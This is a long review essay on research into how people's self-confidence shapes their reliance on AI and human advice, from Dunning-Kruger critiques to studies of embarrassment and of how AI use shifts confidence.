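In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic placed themselves at about the 62nd percentile on average, when their scores put them at about the 12th. Kruger and Dunning argued that giving a right answer often takes the same skill as recognising one. Someone with poor grammar, for example, can't see her own mistakes. If they are right, the people who would gain most from help are the least likely to see that they need it.

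Critics, starting with Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, replied that two ordinary facts could produce much of the pattern. One is that most people think they are somewhat better than average. If everybody, whatever their skill, guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, people in the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points on average, and people in the top quarter would underestimate themselves by more than 20. These results would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though low scorers had no less insight into themselves than high scorers.

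The other fact is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A test score depends partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include unlucky people who usually do better. If these people estimate their scores from their usual results, they will seem overconfident on this test and less so on the next.

The critics accept that low scorers overestimate themselves but dispute why. Someone who turns down useful help out of overconfidence loses out whatever the cause. But the criticism matters when testing a remedy, because people chosen for misjudging one score will tend to judge the next one better even without training.

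### Overestimation and reliance on a logic test

*Knowing About Knowing* tested whether people who overestimate themselves rely less on AI. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave 249 people difficult logic questions, each with a short passage and four options. In one passage, a physician notes that prescriptions for ulcer medicine are much rarer in one country than in two others, and concludes that people in that country must suffer fewer ulcers. Participants had to choose the statement that most strengthened the argument.

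Participants answered each question alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They did this for two sets of six questions, with four more questions in between. The AI was right on four questions in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right, and the researchers subtracted the real score, so someone who guessed five but got three right had overestimated by two. In the first set, 101 people overestimated their scores.

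| First set of questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores were much less likely to switch, and they missed most of their chances to correct a mistake. They would have got 67% right by copying the AI every time. The last row is less reliable because the AI was wrong on only two questions in each set, so a participant could have had only one such case or none.

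However, the comparison is partly circular, because the score people were estimating already depended on how they had used the AI. Suppose two people each start with three right answers and expect to finish with four. One accepts a good correction, finishes with four and counts as accurate. The other refuses it, so she finishes with three and counts as overestimating. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that using AI can also make people overestimate their performance.

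He and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Among the 63 people with the lowest scores, 73% had overestimated themselves, compared with 11% of the 63 with the highest. But the test had only six questions, so someone who got one right could overestimate by up to five, while someone who got all six right couldn't overestimate at all. Some of the difference between the groups would appear even if everyone guessed their score at random.

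### What the tutorial changed

Half of the participants received a tutorial on the four questions between the two sets. It showed them the right answers and explained why any other choice was wrong. They also saw that the AI had answered two of the four incorrectly. The other participants answered the same four questions without feedback.

Among the 87 people who took the tutorial after misjudging their first score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. How their decisions changed depended on whether they had first overestimated or underestimated their score.

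| Before and after the tutorial | Underestimated at first (37 people) | Overestimated at first (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

The three declines among people who had underrated themselves were statistically significant, but none of the three gains among people who had overrated themselves met the strict threshold the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

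He et al. suggest that people who learned they were better than they had thought may have started to feel superior to the AI, or that its mistakes may have put them off. The second explanation fits poorly with participants' ratings of trust in the AI, which hardly changed (from 3.00 to 3.02 out of 5).

Luck could explain much of this, even if the tutorial had no effect. People who do better than they expected have often made lucky guesses, while those who do worse have often been unlucky, and neither group is likely to have the same luck twice. Both groups' scores moved towards the overall average of 57%, as expected from regression to the mean. To rule this out, the study would have needed a comparison group who had misjudged themselves in the same way but had no tutorial. Luck could also explain the improvement in self-assessment, particularly since the analysis left out everyone who had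 judged their first score correctly and so could only get worse.

He and colleagues also compared all participants with and without the tutorial on the second set, and found no clear effect of the tutorial on accuracy or reliance. They suggest that benefits for some people cancelled out harm to others. The tutorial may instead have had little effect on anyone's decisions.

They also report that, among people who had overestimated themselves, those whose overestimation fell the most also improved the most (a correlation of −0.77). Much of this correlation is arithmetic, because overestimation is the estimated score minus the real one, so getting more answers right reduces it even if the estimate stays the same.

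Some participants also saw explanations of the AI's advice, which highlighted the phrases that most influenced its answer. The explanations had no detectable effect on self-assessment or reliance, and only 28% of the people who saw them rated them clearly positively.

### Confident people and good advice

Recording people's confidence before they see any advice avoids the circularity in the logic experiment. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) did this with 121 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read short summaries of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. They answered on a slider, and the distance from the middle measured their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and were told the AI was either 51% or 80% accurate.

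These are the shares of disagreements in which participants switched to the AI's prediction:

| | AI said to be 51% accurate | AI said to be 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in their first answer | 16% | 30% |
| Unsure of their first answer | 40% | 45% |

Unsure participants accepted advice from an AI described as little better than chance more often than confident participants accepted advice from one described as 80% accurate. The stated accuracy made a clear difference only to confident participants. People who doubt themselves may therefore be less careful about whose advice they take.

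Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that changing people's self-confidence could improve joint performance by nearly 50%. They didn't test this, but calculated it from the difference between how often confident and unsure participants accepted advice. Getting the full benefit would require lowering people's confidence when the AI was right and raising it when the AI was wrong, but anyone who knew when the AI was right could simply give people the right answer.

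In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) conclude that people's confidence in themselves, rather than in the AI, determines whether they accept its suggestions. They combined an experiment with a mathematical model of how good and bad experiences change both kinds of confidence. They also found that people often blamed themselves when the AI was at fault. This can create a vicious circle in which people follow bad advice, lose confidence in themselves and rely even more on the AI that misled them.

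People's confidence in the AI can matter too. In the face-matching experiment, trust in the system predicted improvement about as well as self-confidence did. According to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), research on reminders and study notes has found that people weigh their confidence in the aid as well as in themselves.

In the trivia tournament that Gor and colleagues ran, teams that were confident in a wrong answer failed to use an AI teammate's right answer 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for teams that were unsure. Confident teams accounted for about 30 of the 39 cases in which a team missed the AI's right answer. Unsure teams were more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion (8.8%, compared with 1.3% for confident teams), but the 8.8% represents only 3 cases out of 34.

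Strong teams tended to under-rely on AI and weak teams to over-rely on it, while teams of middling skill had the best balance. With only nine teams, one or two could have produced this pattern, but there was a similar result in the phase where teams could mute an AI teammate to stop it from answering on its own. Muting earned points for eight of the nine teams, and the exception was a strong team that muted too readily.

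A strong team can reject good suggestions even when it judges its own ability accurately. A team that is right 90% of the time when it feels confident should usually ignore an AI that is right 60% of the time, so it will reject some correct suggestions. An overconfident team will too, so counting these rejections isn't enough to tell the two apart.

Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* rejected far more good advice than the trivia teams did. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Switching therefore corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82, a net gain of 57 right answers. Accepting the AI's answer in all these cases would have gained 815.

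The dermatologists may have overrated themselves, but they also reported relatively little trust in the AI and were used to high-stakes decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues list overestimating one's own ability as one possible cause of under-reliance, along with distrust after past errors and general discomfort with automation. Telling these causes apart would require asking doctors how often they expect to be right and comparing that with how often they are right.

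### Feedback on confidence

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's self-confidence before they used an AI. Participants read profiles that included age, education and occupation, and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. The researchers grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was correct. For example, someone who feels 80% sure of a set of answers but gets 60% of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

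In the first of three studies, 94 people made these predictions with AI help and no correction. People whose confidence was further from their accuracy showed more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). But both measures count wrong final answers, so people who were bad at the task would tend to show more of both.

The second study compared three ways of correcting self-confidence when participants had no AI advice. Some of the 241 participants had to explain why their answer might be wrong before they rated their confidence. Others could bet up to 10 coins on each answer. A third group first made 20 practice predictions. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and after the practice they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. The remaining participants received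 no correction.

Explaining why an answer might be wrong and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but betting did not, possibly because the maximum bet was worth only five cents. All three methods made people's answers more accurate. Explaining was the most mentally demanding. People who received no correction had the worst match between confidence and ability, yet they were more likely than those in the explaining and feedback groups to think the two matched.

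The third study tested whether feedback improved decisions made with an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. Of 117 participants, 57 received the practice and feedback beforehand. Their confidence matched their accuracy better than the other participants' did, their final answers were more accurate, and they under-relied on the AI less. But their over-reliance did not clearly change, and neither did their accuracy on questions where they had first disagreed with the AI.

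The feedback improved final answers mainly by making people better at predicting incomes. After practising on 20 extra profiles with the correct answers, they were right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, and seeing it did not clearly improve their accuracy. Feedback also led people to side more often with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, people who had received feedback made more mistakes than those who had not.

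Years of feedback may not cure overconfidence. In *Overconfidence persists despite years of accurate, precise, public, and continuous feedback*, Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries. The players had public ratings based on their results and an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience, but they were still overconfident. They may have believed that their ratings hadn't caught up with their real strength. It would be harder for someone to believe this about 20 salary predictions they had just made. In *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* (Association for Psychological Science), Dunning calls overconfidence inevitable but argues that people can manage it if they know about it.

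### Showing who is likelier to be right

A program can judge people's ability for them, so they don't have to learn to do it themselves. In *Who Should I Trust* (2023), 289 people first made 20 income predictions each, alone. A program used these to model how each person made decisions and estimate how likely that person was to be right about each new profile. It then compared this estimate with the confidence of an AI that was right 70% of the time. The researchers used the comparison in three ways, each with a different group.

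| What participants saw | Final answers right |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 72.1% |
| The AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| The same, plus who was likelier to be right | 75.8% |
| The AI's answer, but only after a first answer if the person was likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| An explanation, plus the AI's answer only if the AI was likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing the AI's confidence by itself did not improve accuracy. Selectively asking people for a first answer raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance. The other two methods raised it by three or four points, but the evidence for these gains was weaker. All three methods helped mainly by making people less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, and they did not clearly change how confident people felt in their decisions. By contrast, the logic tutorial improved people's self-assessments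 but did not clearly improve their decisions overall.

Of the people who saw the program's estimates, 23% doubted that it could judge their ability and 25% ignored the estimates. One objected that "The AI did not actually know about me", which is similar to a worry that puts people off medical AI, that it will treat them like everyone else.

### Asking for a first answer

In the most successful method in *Who Should I Trust*, people gave their own answer first only when they were more likely than the AI to be right. Otherwise, they saw the AI's answer immediately. Choosing when to ask for a first answer may matter because answering first makes people think for themselves but also gives them something to defend. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who had already answered were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them. Even when they rightly changed a wrong answer,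 they felt no more confident than when they made mistakes.

Asking everyone for a first answer on every question does not reliably correct overconfidence. The trivia teams, the share-price forecasters and the people who took the logic test all gave first answers, and many of them still refused good advice.

Dana has no program to estimate her chances of reading a particular colleague correctly, and she rarely finds out whether she was right. She can still write down what she thinks his message means before she asks the chatbot. That would partly protect her from a bad answer, but it might also make her quicker to dismiss a good one.

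## Self-assessed social skill and the choice between human and machine help

Dana has to judge how well she reads people before she can decide whether she needs help. Research on empathy suggests that her judgement will be little better than a guess.

### How well people know their own social skill

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Psychologists measure it with tests, such as the eyes test, and with self-report questionnaires. Murphy and Lilienfeld's *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants to see whether the two agree. Self-ratings explained only about 1% of the variation in test scores (a correlation of about 0.1), so a person in the top half for self-rated empathy has roughly a 53% chance of being in the top half on the test. Self-ratings of a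 different trait, how strongly people share others' feelings, predicted test scores about as well.

Some empathy questionnaires ask about habits, such as trying to see things from another person's side, which people may do often without doing it well. Asking people directly about their skill doesn't seem to solve this problem. In *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, participants rated how easily they recognise emotions and then took four emotion recognition tests, and their ratings were unrelated to their scores.

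The tests themselves may partly explain this result. In the same study, test scores also did not predict how well people said they functioned socially or how interested they were in jobs that involve dealing with people. Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2019), in *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?*, point out that few studies had compared people's beliefs about their ability with how well they read moving or spontaneous expressions. Dana might do badly with photographs of strangers and still be right that she understands her friends. The 1% figure therefore shows how poorly people predict their test scores, but they may judge their everyday skill more accurately.

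People know more about how well they recognise faces. *Forgetting faces over a week* describes several studies in which self-ratings correlated moderately with test scores, although Matsuyoshi and Watanabe (2020) call this insight "modest, not good" in their title. Carragher and colleagues found almost no such insight when people matched photographs of strangers. Feedback is one plausible reason for the difference, because someone who greets a stranger as a friend learns of the mistake within seconds.

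Mistakes about other people's feelings are hard to notice. If Dana apologises because she thinks her colleague is angry, he will probably say "no problem" whether he was angry or not. If she wrongly decides he is fine, he may say nothing and stop asking for her opinion.

Suppose a colleague's later behaviour seems to fit Dana's reading of a message 95% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. If she is right about 60% of messages, her reading will seem correct 89% of the time. A friend who is right about 80% of messages will seem correct 92% of the time. Both will conclude that they are good at reading messages, and neither could tell from experience who is better.

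### What the reliance model predicts

In Lee and Moray's model, people use a helper when they trust it more than they trust themselves. If self-confidence has little to do with skill, the people who ask for help won't be the ones who need it most.

In a hypothetical group, half the people read messages correctly 60% of the time and the other half 80%, and everyone can use a chatbot that is right 70% of the time. If everyone knew their own skill, the weaker half would take the chatbot's answers, the stronger half would keep their own, and the group would average 75%. If only 53% of each half made the better choice because the rest overrated or underrated themselves, the average would be 70.3%, only 0.3 points above what the group would get without the chatbot.

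The model also predicts that self-doubt makes people more willing to accept help from a machine but doesn't make them prefer it to help from a person. Suppose Dana's trust in her friend is 8 out of 10 and her trust in the chatbot is 6. If her confidence in herself is 9, she will ask neither. If it is 7, she will consider only her friend. If it is 4, she will consider both, but she will still trust her friend more.

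Fear of being judged can change whether Dana asks her friend or the chatbot without changing her opinion of her own skill or her friend's. Suppose she worries that her friend will think less of her for needing help with a one-line message, and that this worry takes 3 points off the appeal of asking. The friend's score falls to 5, which makes the chatbot the better choice.

A study that offers people only a chatbot can't separate these two motives, because both would make people use the chatbot more. The motives also tend to occur together, since someone who thinks she is bad at reading people may be ashamed to ask about it.

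### Who turns to a chatbot

People with social anxiety have both motives, because they expect to do badly with people and fear what others will think. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 159 adults, most in their early twenties, whether they would use a chatbot to manage social anxiety (*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*). About 25% of those with no symptoms said they would not, compared with 7% of those with severe or very severe symptoms. After adjusting for past chatbot use, the odds of being more willing were about three times as high in the severe and very severe groups as in the group with no symptoms. People with mild or moderate symptoms did not clearly differ from those with none.

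This evidence is weaker than it looks because people without social anxiety have little reason to want help with it from anyone, and the survey didn't ask whether respondents would rather have seen a person. The severe group also had only 14 people, and the very severe group had 27. Many more respondents said they were willing to use a chatbot for social anxiety than had actually used one, and 80% had not done so in the previous six months. In follow-up interviews with 17 people, those with severe symptoms valued that a chatbot didn't judge them and seemed to understand them, while those with milder symptoms cared more about its accuracy. This fits the idea that fear of judgement matters more as anxiety gets worse, but 17 interviews are too few to establish it.

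Greenwood and Shang (2026), in *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal*, surveyed 361 American chatbot users aged 18–24 or 48–54. Lonelier people were slightly more likely to say that chatbots are easier to deal with than humans (a correlation of 0.11), as were people who worry about whether others really love them (0.15). These correlations explain about 1% and 2% of the differences in this view between people. Neither trait predicted how often people used chatbots or how much comfort they got from them.

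Other studies also found that loneliness and isolation predicted little. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people with smaller social networks told chatbots slightly more about themselves (a standardized coefficient of −0.10 for network size) but did not use them more intensively. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the 28-day ChatGPT trial, reports that people who started out lonelier did not become more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, though earlier use of companion chatbots did predict dependence. The effect of loneliness is also hard to separate from that of social anxiety, because the two are strongly correlated (above 0.7, according to a figure cited in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*).

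Shi and colleagues come closer to separating the motives, because their participants chose between an AI and a human stranger. The researchers had 1,894 people rate both partners before choosing, or just afterwards in one study. Those who chose the AI thought it would be less judgmental than the human by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale, while those who chose the human saw almost no difference (0.06 points).

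Shi and colleagues then used four beliefs together to predict the choice. Expecting better emotional support from the human was associated with 3.25 times the odds of choosing the human, and expecting the human to be less judgmental with 2.25 times the odds. The associations were weaker for advice quality (odds ratio 1.40) and confidentiality (1.36). Expecting less judgment therefore predicted the choice even among people who expected the same quality of support. But people may adjust their beliefs to fit a choice they are already inclined to make. Participants also did not rate their own social skill.

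Asking a friend can also be harder than asking a chatbot. After a week of getting advice from chatbots, participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) felt more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend (by 0.62 standard deviations), an expert (0.66) or an acquaintance (1.26). That week may have widened these gaps, since some groups had become less comfortable with human sources. Comfort also differs from preference. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants still leaned towards close friends and family for advice after three weeks of talking to an AI.

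Besides fear of judgement, worry about being a nuisance can make people uncomfortable asking for help. In interviews for *From Content to Strategy* (2026), people who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others said they worried about annoying friends with too many questions. Some also wanted a neutral third party, because friends can draw only on their own experience. Many described AI as a last resort, so they may have used it without preferring it to human help.

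### Experiments on embarrassment

Experiments can change how much people fear being judged without changing their social skill. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, told 98 students to collect a product by asking for it aloud in one of two rooms, one staffed by a person and the other by a robot. Some had to ask for the product they found most embarrassing out of haemorrhoid cream, a sex toy and a chlamydia test. The others had to ask for the least embarrassing of three ordinary products, such as hand cream.

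When the product was embarrassing, 75% of students chose the robot, compared with only 32% when it was ordinary. Embarrassment alone was enough to change the majority preference from a human to a machine. Picking up hand cream doesn't require skill at reading people, so doubt about that skill can't explain the difference.

In a second experiment, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy. Those who imagined having a sexually transmitted disease expected to feel much less judged by a robot than by a human (2.77 vs. 4.10 out of 7), but were only slightly more willing to use the pharmacy with the robot than the one with the human (5.48 vs. 5.15). Those who imagined having an ear infection expected to feel equally unjudged by both, and preferred the human to the robot (5.94 vs. 5.24). People were still reluctant to use a robot, and embarrassment had to outweigh that reluctance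 for them to prefer it.

Holthöwer and van Doorn also showed 11,815 Facebook users in Britain an advertisement for an online chat about body fat. When the text mentioned obesity, 1.26% clicked on the version with a robot adviser and 0.74% on the version with a human, or about 37 and 22 clicks if the four audiences were equal in size. The robot version also had a higher click rate when the text mentioned fitness (0.93% and 0.73%), though that difference could easily be chance. With so few clicks, the advertisements are weak evidence that embarrassment led people to choose the robot.

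*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested a situation that involves more conversation than collecting a product and is closer to confiding in a helper. An animated interviewer on a screen asked people about their health and mood. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a woman in another room was watching and choosing its replies. Each statement was true for some participants and false for others.

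People who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, by about 0.39 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistic), and tried less hard to make a good impression (0.37). Whether a person was really in control made no detectable difference to either measure, so the differences came from the belief that somebody was watching. According to Health Exec's *Patients share more with virtual docs*, participants who thought they were talking to a computer also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

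Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people but kept only 154 for the main analysis, partly because they removed everyone who hadn't believed what they were told. The people who disbelieved may have differed between the two groups, which makes the comparison less reliable. The interviewer also gave no advice, so the study didn't test whether people who tell a machine things they would hide from a friend would also listen to its opinion.

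A machine can lose this advantage if it seems too human. In another of Holthöwer and van Doorn's experiments, people were less willing to get an embarrassing product from a very humanlike robot than from a machinelike one (5.15 versus 5.56 out of 7), because they felt more judged by it. Holthöwer and van Doorn also cite Pitardi and colleagues, who found that robots reduce embarrassment because people think them less able to form opinions. People's doubts about a machine's mind count against it when they want to be understood, but reassure them when they would rather not be.

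People may see a chatbot as less judgmental than a person but more judgmental than a search box, which could explain two findings that seem to conflict. Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes research by Jin, Walker and Reczek in which shoppers buying products such as diarrhoea medicine preferred a chatbot to a human, even at home alone. Worcester State University's *When AI Chatbots Are a Little too Personal* reports that people searching online are less likely to use a chatbot if they expect the search to be embarrassing, because using a chatbot feels like having someone else there.

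Fear of judgement may also explain why people preferred to be assessed by a machine in the loan and chemical-plant experiments. Someone who asks a chatbot because she is embarrassed to ask a friend doesn't necessarily think the chatbot understands people better. She may get worse advice as a result, and her fear may be exaggerated, since participants in Shi and colleagues' study found strangers much less judgmental than they had feared.

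### Testing skill, task and helper together

Together, the two halves of this research suggest that people who think highly of their own social skill will be especially unwilling to take a machine's advice on social tasks. Testing this requires an experiment that varies both the helper (human or AI) and the task (social or analytical) and measures how good people think they are at each task. Searches found no such experiment, though they were not exhaustive.

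Several studies cover part of the question. Smith, Allaham and Wiese varied the helper and the task. Horowitz and Kahn varied the helper and used practice scores as a stand-in for confidence, but only for recognising aircraft. Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues (2024) studied task domain and self-confidence together, but only for reliance on algorithms. In *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans*, players received suggestions from a human or an AI, but the task was a card game.

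Perhaps the closest study is *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, which reports seven experiments with 60 to 120 people each. Participants judged an AI to be more confident in its decisions than a human on visual tasks and general knowledge, but not on recognising emotions. The emotion experiment had only 60 participants, so it could have missed a modest difference. Participants were also judging the helper's confidence, not their own.

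A full test could use short messages whose writers had recorded at the time whether they were angry, along with number puzzles of similar difficulty. Participants would answer each question alone, estimate their chance of being right, see advice and answer again. Later they would choose between a human adviser, an AI and no help. If the researchers used only questions that a real human and a real AI had answered the same way, they could truthfully attribute the advice to either one.

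Researchers would also need to change people's confidence, because confident people may differ from unsure ones in other ways. Randomly assigning participants easy or hard practice questions would do this without teaching them much. To separate self-doubt from fear of judgement, researchers would show the adviser the first answers of half the participants, with their names attached, and tell the adviser nothing about the other half.

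If only self-doubt matters, hard practice questions should make people use both advisers more, without changing which one they choose. If fear of judgement matters, people should switch from the human to the AI when the adviser can see their answers. If the combined claim is right, confidence should reduce the use of AI advice more than human advice, and this gap should be larger for messages than for puzzles, even when nobody can see the answers.

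Horowitz and Kahn's results give a slight reason to expect the first part of that pattern, since people who did well during practice became less willing to follow an AI but no less willing to follow a well-trained human. However, the experiment would need about 1,570 people per adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting that the correlation between confidence and use is 0.1 stronger for one adviser than for the other.

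## How machine help changes people's view of their own ability

Dana's confidence in reading her colleague affects whether she asks a chatbot, but asking may also change her confidence. If the chatbot's answers keep including things she missed in his messages, she may decide she is worse at reading him than she thought. If she adopts its readings and they sound convincing, she may start to think of herself as perceptive. Either change would affect whether she asks next time.

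### A partner described as a machine

In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell about change of mind* (Sanchez, Tomei and colleagues, 2024), 14 adults watched two patches of moving dots and judged which patch's motion was closer to vertical. They said whether they were sure of their answer, saw a partner's answer, and could then switch. The partner was supposedly another person in some blocks of trials and a machine-learning algorithm in others. The researchers had programmed both to be right on 80% of hard trials, 90% of medium ones and 100% of easy ones.

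Before seeing their partner's answer on each trial, participants said they were sure of their own on 59% of trials with the supposed machine and 63% with the supposed human, though their first answers were about equally accurate with both. When the partner disagreed, they switched answers 54% of the time with the machine and 35% with the human.

*Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence* (Dolan, 2025) describes its result as a drop in confidence caused by the machine. But the experiment has no confidence ratings from people working alone, so believing they were working with a human may have raised people's confidence instead.

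The difference in confidence also explains little of the difference in switching. Participants switched about 49 percentage points more often when they were unsure than when they were sure, so being sure on 4% fewer trials would add only about 2 points of switching. The gap between the partners was 19 points, and most of it presumably came from participants trusting the machine more.

Sanchez told Dolan that participants may have assumed the machine was better at the task, although they had been told it was no better than a human. The paper mentions only an instruction that the machine, like a person, could make mistakes. If that was all participants heard, they could expect the machine to be better without contradicting what they were told. They may also have needed to feel more certain before calling themselves "sure" beside a machine, even if they felt no less certain about the dots.

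Deferring to the machine improved participants' accuracy. Their first answers were right 76% of the time, and their final answers were right 87% of the time with the machine and 82% with the human. Sanchez and colleagues warn that the direction of these effects may depend on the person and the context. The sample was also small, with 14 people, though each completed 576 trials.

### Confidence that moves towards the AI's

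In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied an AI that showed how sure it was of its answers, unlike Sanchez's partners. They asked 270 Americans to predict from short profiles whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with the AI and 40 more alone. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer and their confidence in it before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants' own answers were right 64% of the time.

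Participants' average confidence in their own answers was 0.42 standard deviations closer to the AI's confidence in the middle stage, when the AI was present, than in the first stage. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations closer than in the first. Half of the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. Their confidence shifted less while the AI was present (0.32, compared with 0.53 for participants without feedback), and no clear shift remained afterwards.

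Li and colleagues suggest that people imitate the AI's confidence, as they do with human partners. That is plausible, but every participant worked with the same AI, and most started out less confident than it was. If practice alone made people more confident, they would have moved towards the AI's average of 80.4% anyway. The researchers point out that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so, but regression to the mean could produce that even without an AI. A second AI with an average confidence of 60%, or a group that made all 120 predictions alone, would have shown whether people were imitating the AI.

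In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence raised their own further above their actual accuracy.

Some participants also gave a final answer after seeing the AI's prediction. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points in their first answers and by 3.0 points in their final answers. This second shift is mostly sensible, because someone who adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time should be about 80% sure of it.

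### Confidence after written advice

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* reports two experiments by Clara Colombatto, Sean Rintel and Lev Tankelevitch, in which people planned events such as a staff retreat and a dinner party. Before and after planning each event, they rated their confidence in planning it from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 200 people could press a button to see advice ChatGPT had written beforehand. They pressed it for 81% of events, and more often when they had less confidence in themselves or more confidence in the AI. People who declined the advice gained more self-confidence than people who took it. But people who decline advice may find planning easier, so the second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not.

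The published coefficients from the second experiment suggest that the effect of advice on self-confidence depended on how confident people were at the start. Compared with people who saw no advice, those who saw it finished more confident if they had started with low confidence, less confident if they had started with high confidence, and about equally confident if they had started at the average. This pattern only just reached statistical significance. The researchers conclude more broadly that advice raises self-confidence.

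Everyone planned the last event without help. People who had received advice on the previous two events were no more or less confident beforehand than people who had received none. This seems to conflict with the lasting shift in income prediction, but people there received 40 pieces of advice rather than two, and the planning advice came with no confidence score. In a comparison group that never saw advice, self-confidence fell slightly over the planning session, so confidence can change in an experiment without any AI.

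People's plans covered 56% of the steps in a model answer when they had AI advice, compared with 44% without it. But the researchers had removed three important steps from the advice, and people who saw it were less likely to include those steps (18%, compared with 25%).

### Higher scores and the same overestimate

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right, but they got 13.0, about 3.5 more than an earlier sample who had worked without AI.

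The participants' overestimate seems to come from their opinion of ChatGPT. After the test, they estimated that it would have scored 17.7 on its own, but it averaged 13.7. The published spread of these estimates is too wide for a 20-question test, so a few impossible answers probably raised the average. Their estimate of what they would have scored without AI was about 11.6 both before and after the test. They credited the better result to ChatGPT and didn't conclude that they had become better at logic.

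A second study with 452 people included a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

| | Real score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People overestimated their scores by about four questions both with and without AI, so this comparison doesn't support Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. It better supports the claim that AI hid people's mistakes from them. With ChatGPT, they made 6.7 mistakes and thought they had made 2.9, or 43% of the real number. Without it, they made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, or 62%.

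Participants in the first study also had little sense of which answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones.

Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared when people used AI, based on a statistical model that separated a general tendency to overestimate from low scorers' poorer insight into their own performance. The effect was still present in the raw scores, where the lowest-scoring group in the first study overestimated by 4.5 questions and the highest by 1.7. One simple explanation for its disappearance in the model is that the scores revealed little about participants' own skill at logic. Most participants described copying questions into ChatGPT and accepting its answers, so their scores clustered around 14.

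### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

The logic test required an answer to every question, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. Some could see advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was nearly always wrong about these details.

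In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 36% of the time, while people who could ask the AI did so 6% of the time. When the experiment was repeated, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, they were 35% and 1%. Across the three experiments that scored answers, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right.

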